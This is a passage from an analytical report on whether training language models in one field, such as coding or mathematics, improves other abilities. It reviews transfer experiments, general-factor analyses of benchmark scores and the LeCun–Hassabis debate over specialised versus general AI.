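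Other small-model experiments conflict on which fields help which. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* found, like Hu and colleagues, that training on mathematics helps coding more than the reverse. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. In the same study, coding practice improved most other test results for a model already trained to follow instructions. For a model without that training, it made the format of answers so rigid that the graders sometimes couldn't extract them.

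Training on tasks that don't resemble useful work can still improve a model's performance on other tasks. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, using the same recipe for each. On 3,100 reasoning puzzles that none of the copies had practised, the original model scored 56.0%. Training on coding raised this to 59.0%, mathematics to 62.3% and games to 63.5%. But changes on tests of competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive, so the advantage of games may not reach far beyond puzzles.

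Reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model to use what it learned in pre-training better, which would explain much of this. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in six fields, and found that performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, improved readily even when the models trained on another field. If so, training a model to solve equations could make it more careful in applying the law it learned in pre-training, but couldn't teach it a statute that was missing from its training data.

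Open-ended writing seems to be a separate problem. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that practice on ordinary chat requests, scored by a model that predicts human preferences, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as practice on mathematics did. Practice on mathematics helped open-ended answers much less, because training with a strict right-or-wrong check soon stopped improving them, whatever the prompts. If this holds for larger models, developers who train mainly on checkable work should expect their models' prose to lag behind. That would fit the complaints about Claude's writing, though it wouldn't show what caused them.

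### Longer tasks and larger models

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on multi-step tasks in one of four simulated settings: an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In their early experiments, the model got worse in the other settings as it improved in the one it trained in. A more realistic training setting did little to prevent this. Sokoban prepared the model for the laboratory better than the household did, although the household tasks were much more like laboratory work. The model kept the most ability elsewhere when its training setting gave it a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Adding irrelevant details to a setting also helped.

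Training on one kind of coding task doesn't automatically help a model with others. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) cites evidence that it can even leave the model worse prepared for them. Training on the Surge tasks carried over better, with Kimi K2.7 Code improving by between 4.7 and 20 points on all six outside tests that Mehta and colleagues gave it. The largest gain, on projects that take hours, is also the least certain because it rests on few successes, one in 20 before the training and five in 20 after.

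From records of the model's work, Mehta and colleagues conclude that training taught it "a way of finishing work" more than knowledge of any field. Before training, its typical failed attempt on one of the tests passed 86% of the checks on the requested feature. In one case, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place. After training, on the tasks it newly solved, it kept track of every requirement and tested its work against the request. When it had no compressed files for testing an unpacking program, it first wrote a program to make some. An accountant could use these habits too, but all six tests involved programming or other technical work at a computer.

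Ritchie and colleagues tested whether training on office work improves programming, using a model with 122 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train it on 363 of Surge's office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real programs, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled, from 37.5% to 73.3%, and it added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. This is probably the best evidence that careful working habits can carry over from one field to another. But it comes from a single run by a company that sells such tasks. Some of the gain may also have come from an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6.

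Two reports on training complete assistants cover transfer in the other direction, from coding to other skills. Xiaomi claims that training in about 120,000 coding environments also improved its model's results in mathematics, general reasoning and other work with tools. In *Rufus-Air*, by contrast, a short stage of coding training barely changed the other scores. Scores fell by 0.48 points for following instructions and 0.20 for competition mathematics, and rose by 2.28 for short programming problems. The stage added only about two points to the coding tests it was meant to improve, so there was little improvement to carry over.

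Xiaomi's methods suggest that it didn't want to rely on training in one field carrying over to others. It trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding, search and other fields, then taught one general model to imitate the right specialist for each request. This last step raised the general model's score from 67.8 to 73.4 on a software repair test and from 89.3 to 94.1 on competition mathematics, while its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Gains in checkable skills and a loss in an uncheckable one are what we would expect if the narrowing argument is right, though this is only one test of one model.

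### What small open models can show

Outsiders learn about transfer mostly from small open models because they can control what those models are trained on. If a commercial frontier model does well at law, nobody outside the company knows whether that came from training on law or on code. With an open model, researchers can train it only on mathematics and see whether it improves at other subjects. They can establish that transfer exists, that it sometimes fails, and that the method of training matters.

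The controlled experiments don't show how large the effect will be in a frontier model. Most used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, some of which couldn't format an answer at the start of training. A frontier model has had much broader pre-training, so it may have more relevant knowledge for practice to bring out. It may also have less to gain, since its developer has already taught it good habits. Hu and colleagues found that larger versions of the same open models improved more in the fields they were trained in than smaller versions did, but generalised no better.

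The experiments are also artificial, which probably exaggerates the losses. A company making a general assistant has no reason to train it on mathematics alone. Liu and colleagues found that when a model was later trained on something else, it mostly kept its ability in settings they had included in an earlier round of training but lost ability in those they had left out. A developer can therefore protect many skills by mixing in some practice at each, but it has to know which skills to protect.

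### What this means for selling to a few markets

If training a model to code also made it much better at everything else, the argument that concentrated income narrows ability would fail. But even if coding skills didn't transfer at all, a company could spend its income from programmers on training models to help doctors, so the narrowing would be a business decision that it could reverse.

The experiments suggest that training for programming helps some abilities more than others. Planning, checking and persistence seem to carry over to other long tasks at a computer, so the training that programmers' spending funds probably also improves work on spreadsheets and research assistance. Specialist knowledge and good prose seem to benefit much less, so they are the most likely to fall behind at a company that sells mainly to programmers, unless it pays to train them separately. Xiaomi could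 perhaps regain the four points it lost in creative writing by adding more writing tasks, but it would need a reason to pay for them.

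## Whether models' abilities still rise together

If training for programming improved little except programming, companies with different priorities should be producing models with different strengths, and we should be less and less able to predict how well a model knows the law from its programming score. Researchers can check this by comparing many models across many tests to see whether the models that do best on one test also do best on the others.

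### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they show no such tendency, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Correlations between people's scores on different mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), which looks for the same pattern in AI.

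When all the tests correlate positively, a single number for each person can summarise much of the results. Spearman called this the general factor, or *g*. Researchers often calculate such a number with principal component analysis. They first rescale every test to the same average and spread, so that a test marked out of 800 doesn't count for more than one marked out of 10. They then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between test-takers, called the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences.

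Researchers report what share of the variance each component explains, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The calculation is easy if there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*. After rescaling, each test has a variance of 1, so the total is *k*. If we add up each model's *k* scores, the variance of the sum is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. Principal component analysis requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so we divide the sum by √*k* and its variance by *k*. The first component therefore has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, and its share of the total is

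(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

With four tests and a correlation of 0.90, the first component explains 3.7/4, or 92.5%, of the variance. With a correlation of 0.43, it explains 57%. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would still explain 25%, because there are four of them. With ten tests instead of four, a correlation of 0.43 gives 49%. Percentages from studies with different tests are therefore only roughly comparable.

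A large first component is also compatible with very lopsided progress. Suppose three successive models score 30, 60 and 90 on programming, and 31, 32 and 33 on essay writing. The correlation is 1 and the first component explains all the variance, but programming has gone from one point behind essays to 57 points ahead. Rescaling hides this because it removes the size of the gains. So a strong general factor means that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest, but it doesn't rule out the widening gap that the narrowing argument predicts.

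It also doesn't show the cause. Spearman thought *g* reflected a kind of mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations also arise if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Another theory, mutualism, is that growth in one ability aids growth in others as a child develops. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies this dispute to language models and asks how their general factor has changed over time.

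### A general factor that weakened

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because the oldest models were never run on the newest tests and developers stop reporting results on the old ones. His main comparison over time therefore uses only four tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

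| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The formula for equal correlations reproduces the first three percentages almost exactly. It gives 57% for the last, but the real figure is higher because the correlations in that group were very unequal.

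Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company used the same method, training larger models on more text, so all abilities improved together. Companies then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering or have extra training in code. In the last period, a second component seems to separate tests where long reasoning helps from tests where recall helps.

The last row of the table is based on four models, and Krakauer says the split into two factors is unconfirmed. The usual check is parallel analysis, which shuffles the scores on each test thousands of times to remove any real relationship between the tests, then measures how large the components are by chance. Krakauer couldn't run it on the last period because four models and four tests leave no degrees of freedom. For the period with seven models, the shuffled scores produced a first component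 above 64% about one time in twenty. That would happen much more often with four models, so the 64% is too uncertain to show that the general factor weakened after September 2024.

Krakauer's better evidence comes from adding a fifth test, GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across the five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. Krakauer considers this a real divergence between models. He may be right, but seven models are very few for estimating ten correlations, and the shuffling test still supported only one factor in both periods.

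He also added the models one at a time in order of release, keeping all the earlier ones. On the four original tests, the first component stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93.3%. This method hides recent changes because the big differences between old and new models dominate the result.

### Other reasons why correlations fall

Correlations can fall just because the models in a sample are closer together in overall ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which is the same on every test a model takes, and a specific part, which differs between tests. The correlation between two tests is the variance of the general part divided by the total variance. If the general part has a standard deviation of 3 and the specific part 1, the correlation is 9/10. If the sample includes only models from the same few months, and their general parts have a standard deviation of 1, the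 correlation is 1/2. The first component's share of the variance on four tests drops from 92.5% to 62.5%, even though no model has become more specialised.

A similar effect may explain part of Krakauer's result. His second period lasts 13 months and includes Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with scores on all five tests, while his third lasts only six months. Epoch AI describes the same problem in its own data. Its results for METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. A test that covers only models since December 2024 is more likely to rank them differently from other tests.

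Saturation also lowers correlations between benchmarks. Once all the leading models score about 95% on a test, luck and mistakes in the answer key account for much of the difference between them. Krakauer counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%, and estimates that scores on MMLU will level off at about 94%. The newest models are closest to these ceilings, so saturation would weaken the general factor most in the last period.

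Using the same four tests throughout avoids comparing results from different sets of tests, but it leaves out every recent model whose developer no longer reports results on those four. The four models from after September 2024 are included because they have results on tests that were falling out of use, so they may not be typical.

A single model can also account for most of a change in the general factor. Krakauer emphasises a "rotation" of this factor when DeepSeek V3 is added to the five-test data, meaning that the weights of the tests in the first component changed. The rotation was 6.4 degrees, which is large compared with earlier steps but leaves the weights almost identical. Removing only DeepSeek V3 from the full set rotates the component by nearly as much, so the shift mainly reflects that model's unusual score profile.

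Krakauer's evidence that abilities trade off against each other is weaker still. After he removed the first component from the five-test scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as knowledge improving at the expense of code, and competition mathematics at the expense of arithmetic. But the first component is close to a plain average of the five tests, so each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. If the five tests were equally correlated, the remainders would correlate at −0.25 even without any trade-off, so the negative average is not evidence that training a model to program damages its knowledge. The pattern of correlations may still be informative, since MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively related, as did GSM8K and HumanEval.

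Time has the opposite effect. It makes the general factor look stronger, because later models are better at nearly everything. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted from each score the score he would expect given the model's release date. Over all 19 models with five scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. So models that are unusually good for their release date on one test tend to be unusually good on the others.

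### Larger and newer samples

If models had been diverging since September 2024, the effect should have been large by the summer of 2026. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The company Artificial Analysis had tested all the models itself with the same harness. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, had scores on all twelve tests.

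Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis again supported a single factor. With four tests and the same average correlation, the formula would put the first component's share at 84%, well above Krakauer's 64%. Zhu's sample is much larger than Krakauer's, but it still mixes stronger and weaker models, which raises the correlations. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimated fall is very imprecise, and its range of uncertainty includes zero.

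Four of the twelve tests imitate paid work or long tasks with tools, and the other eight cover things like academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. If developers were improving models at paid work and neglecting everything else, we might expect scores on the four to vary separately from scores on the eight. By the rule that Zhu fixed in advance, the four didn't form a factor of their own. When he predicted each of the four from the other eleven tests, though, three factors accounted for slightly more of the differences between models (81%) than a plain average of the eleven did (77%). The three factors also predicted the academic tests better, so their advantage isn't specific to paid work. The advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods, although those fitted the data less well.

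In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) reached a similar result with a much wider range of tests. They compiled a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the entries missing. When they hid some of the known scores, they predicted them best by using two numbers to describe each model, with a typical error of 4.6 points. They could also predict the rest of a model's published scores from its results on five well-chosen benchmarks, with a typical error of 3.93 points. In the parts of the table without gaps, the first component explained between 78% and 90% of the variance.

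Earlier work found somewhat lower shares. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that their general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 tests. The models, tests and statistical methods differ, so these figures don't establish a rising trend, but they don't support a collapse either.

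Ilić and Gignac also discuss a proposal to define AGI by this pattern of correlations instead of by a level of ability. A general factor appears among people at all levels of intelligence, so it could appear among weak machines too. Oddly, this definition can't be used to judge whether any particular model is general, because correlations between tests describe a group of models. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "artificial general ability", partly because the models' results may reflect what they have learned more than intelligence.

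The ADeLe Team, which has a rival method of measuring AI, explains a limitation that all these studies share. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that every model of a generation has, or one that every model lacks. A group of models could all be unable to learn from last week's mistakes and still show a strong general factor. The team instead chooses 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a task demands, and finds the level of demand at which a model starts to fail.

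### Epoch's index and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI takes the general factor seriously enough to publish a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Because many models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, the overlaps put all the models and benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same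 benchmark. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can fully describe a model, and their prediction errors show where such a number falls short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies are optimising for different things. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

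Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, and all the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights. That is much less than Krakauer's 90%, but this analysis used many more tests, from 2023 or later, including office tasks, video, and computer games. The analysis also had to fill gaps in the data with estimates from similar models.

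The second component was only about as large as chance could produce in the shuffling test. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks such as operating a computer, in which a model carries out many steps with tools, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". The pattern is probably more than noise, because it matches Anthropic's well-known focus on agentic coding.

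Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar. Four of the top five models on their second component are versions of Claude, and competition mathematics again falls at the opposite end. But in their data, web-search tasks also fall at that end, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between agentic work and everything else. They took some of their scores from Epoch, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

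Neither result suggests that benchmarks divide neatly into fields. In a later comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Another passage in Epoch's notes swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's result on one mathematics test therefore predicts its result on another only a little better than it predicts a coding result.

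### Two explanations for one pattern

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want them all.

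Models' scores on different tests can correlate strongly whether skills carry over between fields or companies train for each field separately. Suppose that practice in programming, law and medicine never carries over from one to another. One company spends $10 million on practice material for each field, and a second spends $5 million on each. The first company's model will probably be better at all three, and if we add more companies with different budgets, scores on the three tests will correlate strongly. Someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that some models have more general intelligence, when the differences come from how much the companies spent.

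One way to tell the two explanations apart is to change one ability and see what happens to the others. The experiments on transfer did this and found that some abilities benefit and others don't. Epoch suggests another test, using a benchmark that measures something developers had never prepared for. If models' scores on it still followed their general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of tests.

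Both worlds have precedents. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, was better than any person at go but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned from ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thinks developers' spending on practice environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though they might spend the money even if training carried over well to other tasks.

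The answer matters more for future progress than for today's scores. If abilities rise together mostly because developers train models on everything, models can keep improving across the board as long as developers can afford that training, but a fall in investment would slow progress in every field that needs separate funding.

### Adding people to the comparison

Comparing models only with each other misses a difference between models and people. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles that are hard for many models. Those models do very well on graduate-level science questions, where most people do little better than guessing. No single scale of ability can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of question.

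A statistical model from August 2026 is an attempt to solve this by replacing Epoch's single number with four. The four numbers measure performance on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The model also includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. On scientific knowledge, the best AI models scored above all nine groups, although this has more to do with wide recall than with doing science. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below the experts. On agentic work, they were at about the level of a skilled generalist, but this comparison depends on very few human measurements. These estimates predate GPT-6 Astra.

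The four axes predict left-out scores much better than a single index does, but they depend on sparse data and on assumptions about the test-takers. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different axes. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models has probably improved on the last. Even then, four runs in ten placed some of the human groups differently. The second assumption is reasonable for estimating a new model's ability from a handful of scores, but it partly builds in an upward trend on all four axes.

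### Rising at different speeds

The plainest evidence that abilities have risen is that raw scores in Krakauer's data rose with release date on all five of his main benchmarks. The gains ranged from about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, but these rates are hard to compare because models have less room to improve on tests where they already do well.

A weaker general factor would be compatible with all of this. For example, one company's model might score 40 on both programming and law, and another company's might score 50 on both. A year later, the first company's new model might score 95 on programming and 80 on law, and the second company's might score 80 on programming and 95 on law. The correlation between programming and law scores is 1 for the older models and −1 for the newer ones. Both companies have specialised, but each new model is far better than its predecessor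 at both subjects.

Correlations can't show a shared decline either. If every company's models had lost four points in creative writing, as Xiaomi's did, the correlations between tests would have stayed the same.

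## The argument that specialised systems must win

Some AI researchers want models to specialise much more than they do now. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that specialised systems will beat general ones at the tasks that matter, so the field should stop treating generality as its goal. The paper's best-known co-author is Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

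People seem general, the paper argues, but evolution specialised their abilities for survival. Any system, living or artificial, has limited resources, so the more tasks it takes on, the less it can devote to each. Training on many tasks can also make them interfere with one another. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows how much a system can achieve by concentrating on one problem. The paper concludes that developers should build the strongest specialists they can, with separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, and connect several when a job needs more than one skill.

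The paper's proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is AI that can learn to exceed people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. Success would be measured by how fast it learns. So the paper objects mainly to the idea of one system being good at everything at once, and much less to the idea of one system being able to learn almost anything.

### Whether people are general

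Goldfeder and colleagues think people use circular reasoning when they conclude that human intelligence is general. People see that an educated adult can plan a journey, walk across a room and think about abstract ideas, and that humanity as a whole seems able to specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. But in their view, people are taking the things humans can do as the standard of generality and then finding that humans meet it.

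Their main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He may be the best human player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun explains in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that playing chess well means searching a huge tree of possible moves, and people have neither the speed nor the memory for it.

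This shows that human skill at chess is far below what is possible, but it is weak evidence about the breadth of human abilities. A person who is mediocre at a thousand tasks is still broad. It is also unclear what being objectively good at chess would mean. If Carlsen is bad because a program beats him, then today's best program will become bad as soon as somebody writes a better one. Chess is an awkward example for the claim that people can adapt only to the kinds of task they evolved for, because our ancestors didn't need it and people learn it anyway.

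The example shows that a narrow program can far exceed the best human, but it can't show that the program would beat a general AI system of the same date, because it only compares the program with Carlsen.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there was no such thing as general intelligence. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he argued that people feel general because they can judge themselves only on problems they can imagine, and there are many they can't imagine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

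Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Hassabis meant something weaker by general intelligence. He calls a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both qualify because both are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program.

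Hassabis accepted that a finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he saw chess as evidence that human intelligence is general. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, people have finite memory, time and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

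Suppose somebody has to learn a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts. There are 2^60 combinations, or about a billion billion. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to learn it is to memorise that many answers, which nobody could do. Nearly all possible rules are like this. But they are also useless because their answers are effectively random, so being unable to learn them is a real limitation that hardly matters.

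So each side is right about its own definition, but neither definition helps much in deciding what to build, because no machine has unlimited time and memory and nobody wants one that can learn every random table. The range of useful problems one finite system can handle matters more. Hassabis and LeCun are closer on this than their language suggests, since Hassabis admits some specialisation and the goal in LeCun's paper is a system that can learn any human task. They have not agreed on terms, though. In February 2026 LeCun was still calling humans "extremely specialised", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that in May Hassabis said he believed AGI was possible within five years.

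### What the No Free Lunch theorem says

Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that true generality is impossible. Wolpert and Macready proved the best-known version, which is about searching for the best of many options, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

In their setting, a problem is a function *f* that gives each of a finite number of options one of a finite number of values. An algorithm *a* examines the options one at a time. It can use the values it has already seen to choose the next option, and it never examines the same option twice. After *m* steps it has an ordered list of values, *d*. The theorem is that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, any number of steps *m* and any list *d*,

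Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over every possible function *f*. If we score algorithms only by the values they find, all of them therefore have the same average score over all possible problems.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. The left box contains a coin in four of them. In two of those four, the middle box also contains a coin, and in two the right box does, so finding a coin in the left box doesn't help us choose which box to open next. The same is true whichever box we open first. A careful search strategy therefore does exactly as well, on average, as opening boxes at random.

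A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes, every learning method gets an average of 50% right on examples it hasn't seen. After 99 sunny days, for example, there are two possible 100-day records, one ending in sun and one in rain. If we count both as equally likely, the first 99 days don't help us predict the 100th.

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out a useful general system, because it assumes that a world in which the past predicts the future is no more likely than any one of the far more numerous worlds in which it doesn't. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists, and traces the mistake to this assumption. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real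 situations, because our world is "massively structured".

The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over all possible problems, a specialist also does no better than random search, because it loses exactly as much on some problems as it gains on others. We prefer it only because we care about some problems more than others, and that is equally a reason to prefer a system that is good at a thousand problems we care about.

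*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) describes a sharper version of the theorem, in which all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally weighted problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if a problem is in the set, so is every problem made by shuffling its values among the options. For example, if one problem is to find the highest point on a map of the Alps, the set must also contain every rearrangement of the same heights, including maps with summits next to valley floors. A set containing only real landscapes isn't closed in this way, so some search methods can do better than others on it.

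### How narrow a learner's assumptions must be

Wolpert and Macready anticipated the objection that real problems have structure. They answered that structure alone doesn't justify any particular algorithm. Somebody has to know the structure and build it into the algorithm, because algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all the kinds of structure a world might have. This is the best support the theorem gives to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that a method succeeds by making assumptions that fit its problem.

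However, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one broad assumption, a preference for simplicity, may fit a great many problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but a program that prints a million random digits has to contain nearly all of them. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real data can usually be shortened by far more.

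Neural networks seem to have the same bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was much more likely to generate simple number sequences than complex ones, and that larger versions had a stronger bias. Untrained models with random parameters were also biased towards simple sequences. The researchers then took tables of data on, for example, airline delays and advertisement clicks, rearranged them as images, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases, although nothing in the tables resembled a photograph.

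These results support a general learning method, which isn't quite the same as a general model. A method designed for photographs can learn to predict airline delays, but the resulting model predicts only delays. Someone who wanted advertising forecasts would have to train it again. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept this and still prefer a thousand separately trained specialists to one model that does everything. They need their other arguments to rule out the single model.

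### Dividing a limited budget

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks gives each task almost nothing. They present this as another way to state the No Free Lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument. Wolpert and Macready count only how many options an algorithm examines, not its running time, so their theorem would hold even with unlimited energy.

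The energy argument is more relevant to real AI, though no developer trains for infinitely many tasks. How much a generalist loses depends on how much of its training helps several tasks at once. Suppose a developer spends a budget *B* on *n* tasks, a share *s* of the training helps every task equally, and the rest is split evenly. Each task then benefits from

*B* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

A specialist that spends one unit on its only task gets one unit of benefit. A generalist that spends the same amount across 100 tasks gets 0.01 units per task if none of the spending is shared, but 0.901 if 90% of it benefits every task. With a budget 20 times larger, the generalist gets 2.18 units per task even when only 10% is shared, which is more than the specialist gets. This is a toy calculation, but the larger budget is plausible because a general model can draw income from many markets.

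The experiments on transfer suggest that *s* varies between pairs of tasks. It seems to be fairly high between mathematics and programming, and low between programming and specialist knowledge of law or medicine. So the energy argument may be right for some combinations of tasks and wrong for others. The example of folding proteins and folding laundry favours the argument because the two tasks have so little in common.

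Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to biology, where an organism suited to several environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. They add that competition between companies similarly eliminates products that perform too badly at what customers need. But generalist species such as rats and crows survive well, because conditions change and a specialist can lose the one thing it depends on. Customers may also accept a slightly worse result from a system that can do the whole job.

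Another argument is that planning, or finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, can become impossibly slow in the worst case, even in simple artificial worlds. A specialist can avoid many of the bad cases by restricting the situations it has to deal with. The worst cases are a good reason not to expect a planner that works quickly everywhere, but a general system doesn't need to handle them either, just as a person can find the way home without being able to solve every maze. It could also look for the structure in each problem and choose its method accordingly.

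### Interference between tasks

Training on several tasks can make a model worse at one of them, which researchers call negative transfer. Suppose raising one of the model's parameters would improve its translation, and lowering it would improve its chess. If the developer trains on both, the two adjustments partly cancel out. When a model is too small to learn every task well, learning one can also leave less capacity for the others.

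Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks helps when they share an underlying structure. Interference is therefore a reason to choose combinations of tasks carefully and make the model large enough, but it doesn't show that each task needs its own model. The losses that Hu and colleagues found after training only on coding support broader training, because mixing in other subjects might have prevented them.

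Xiaomi's method for MiMo-V2-Flash partly supports both sides. The company trained its specialists on separate tasks but still combined their skills in one general model, with some loss in creative writing.

### Whether a general model is a set of specialists

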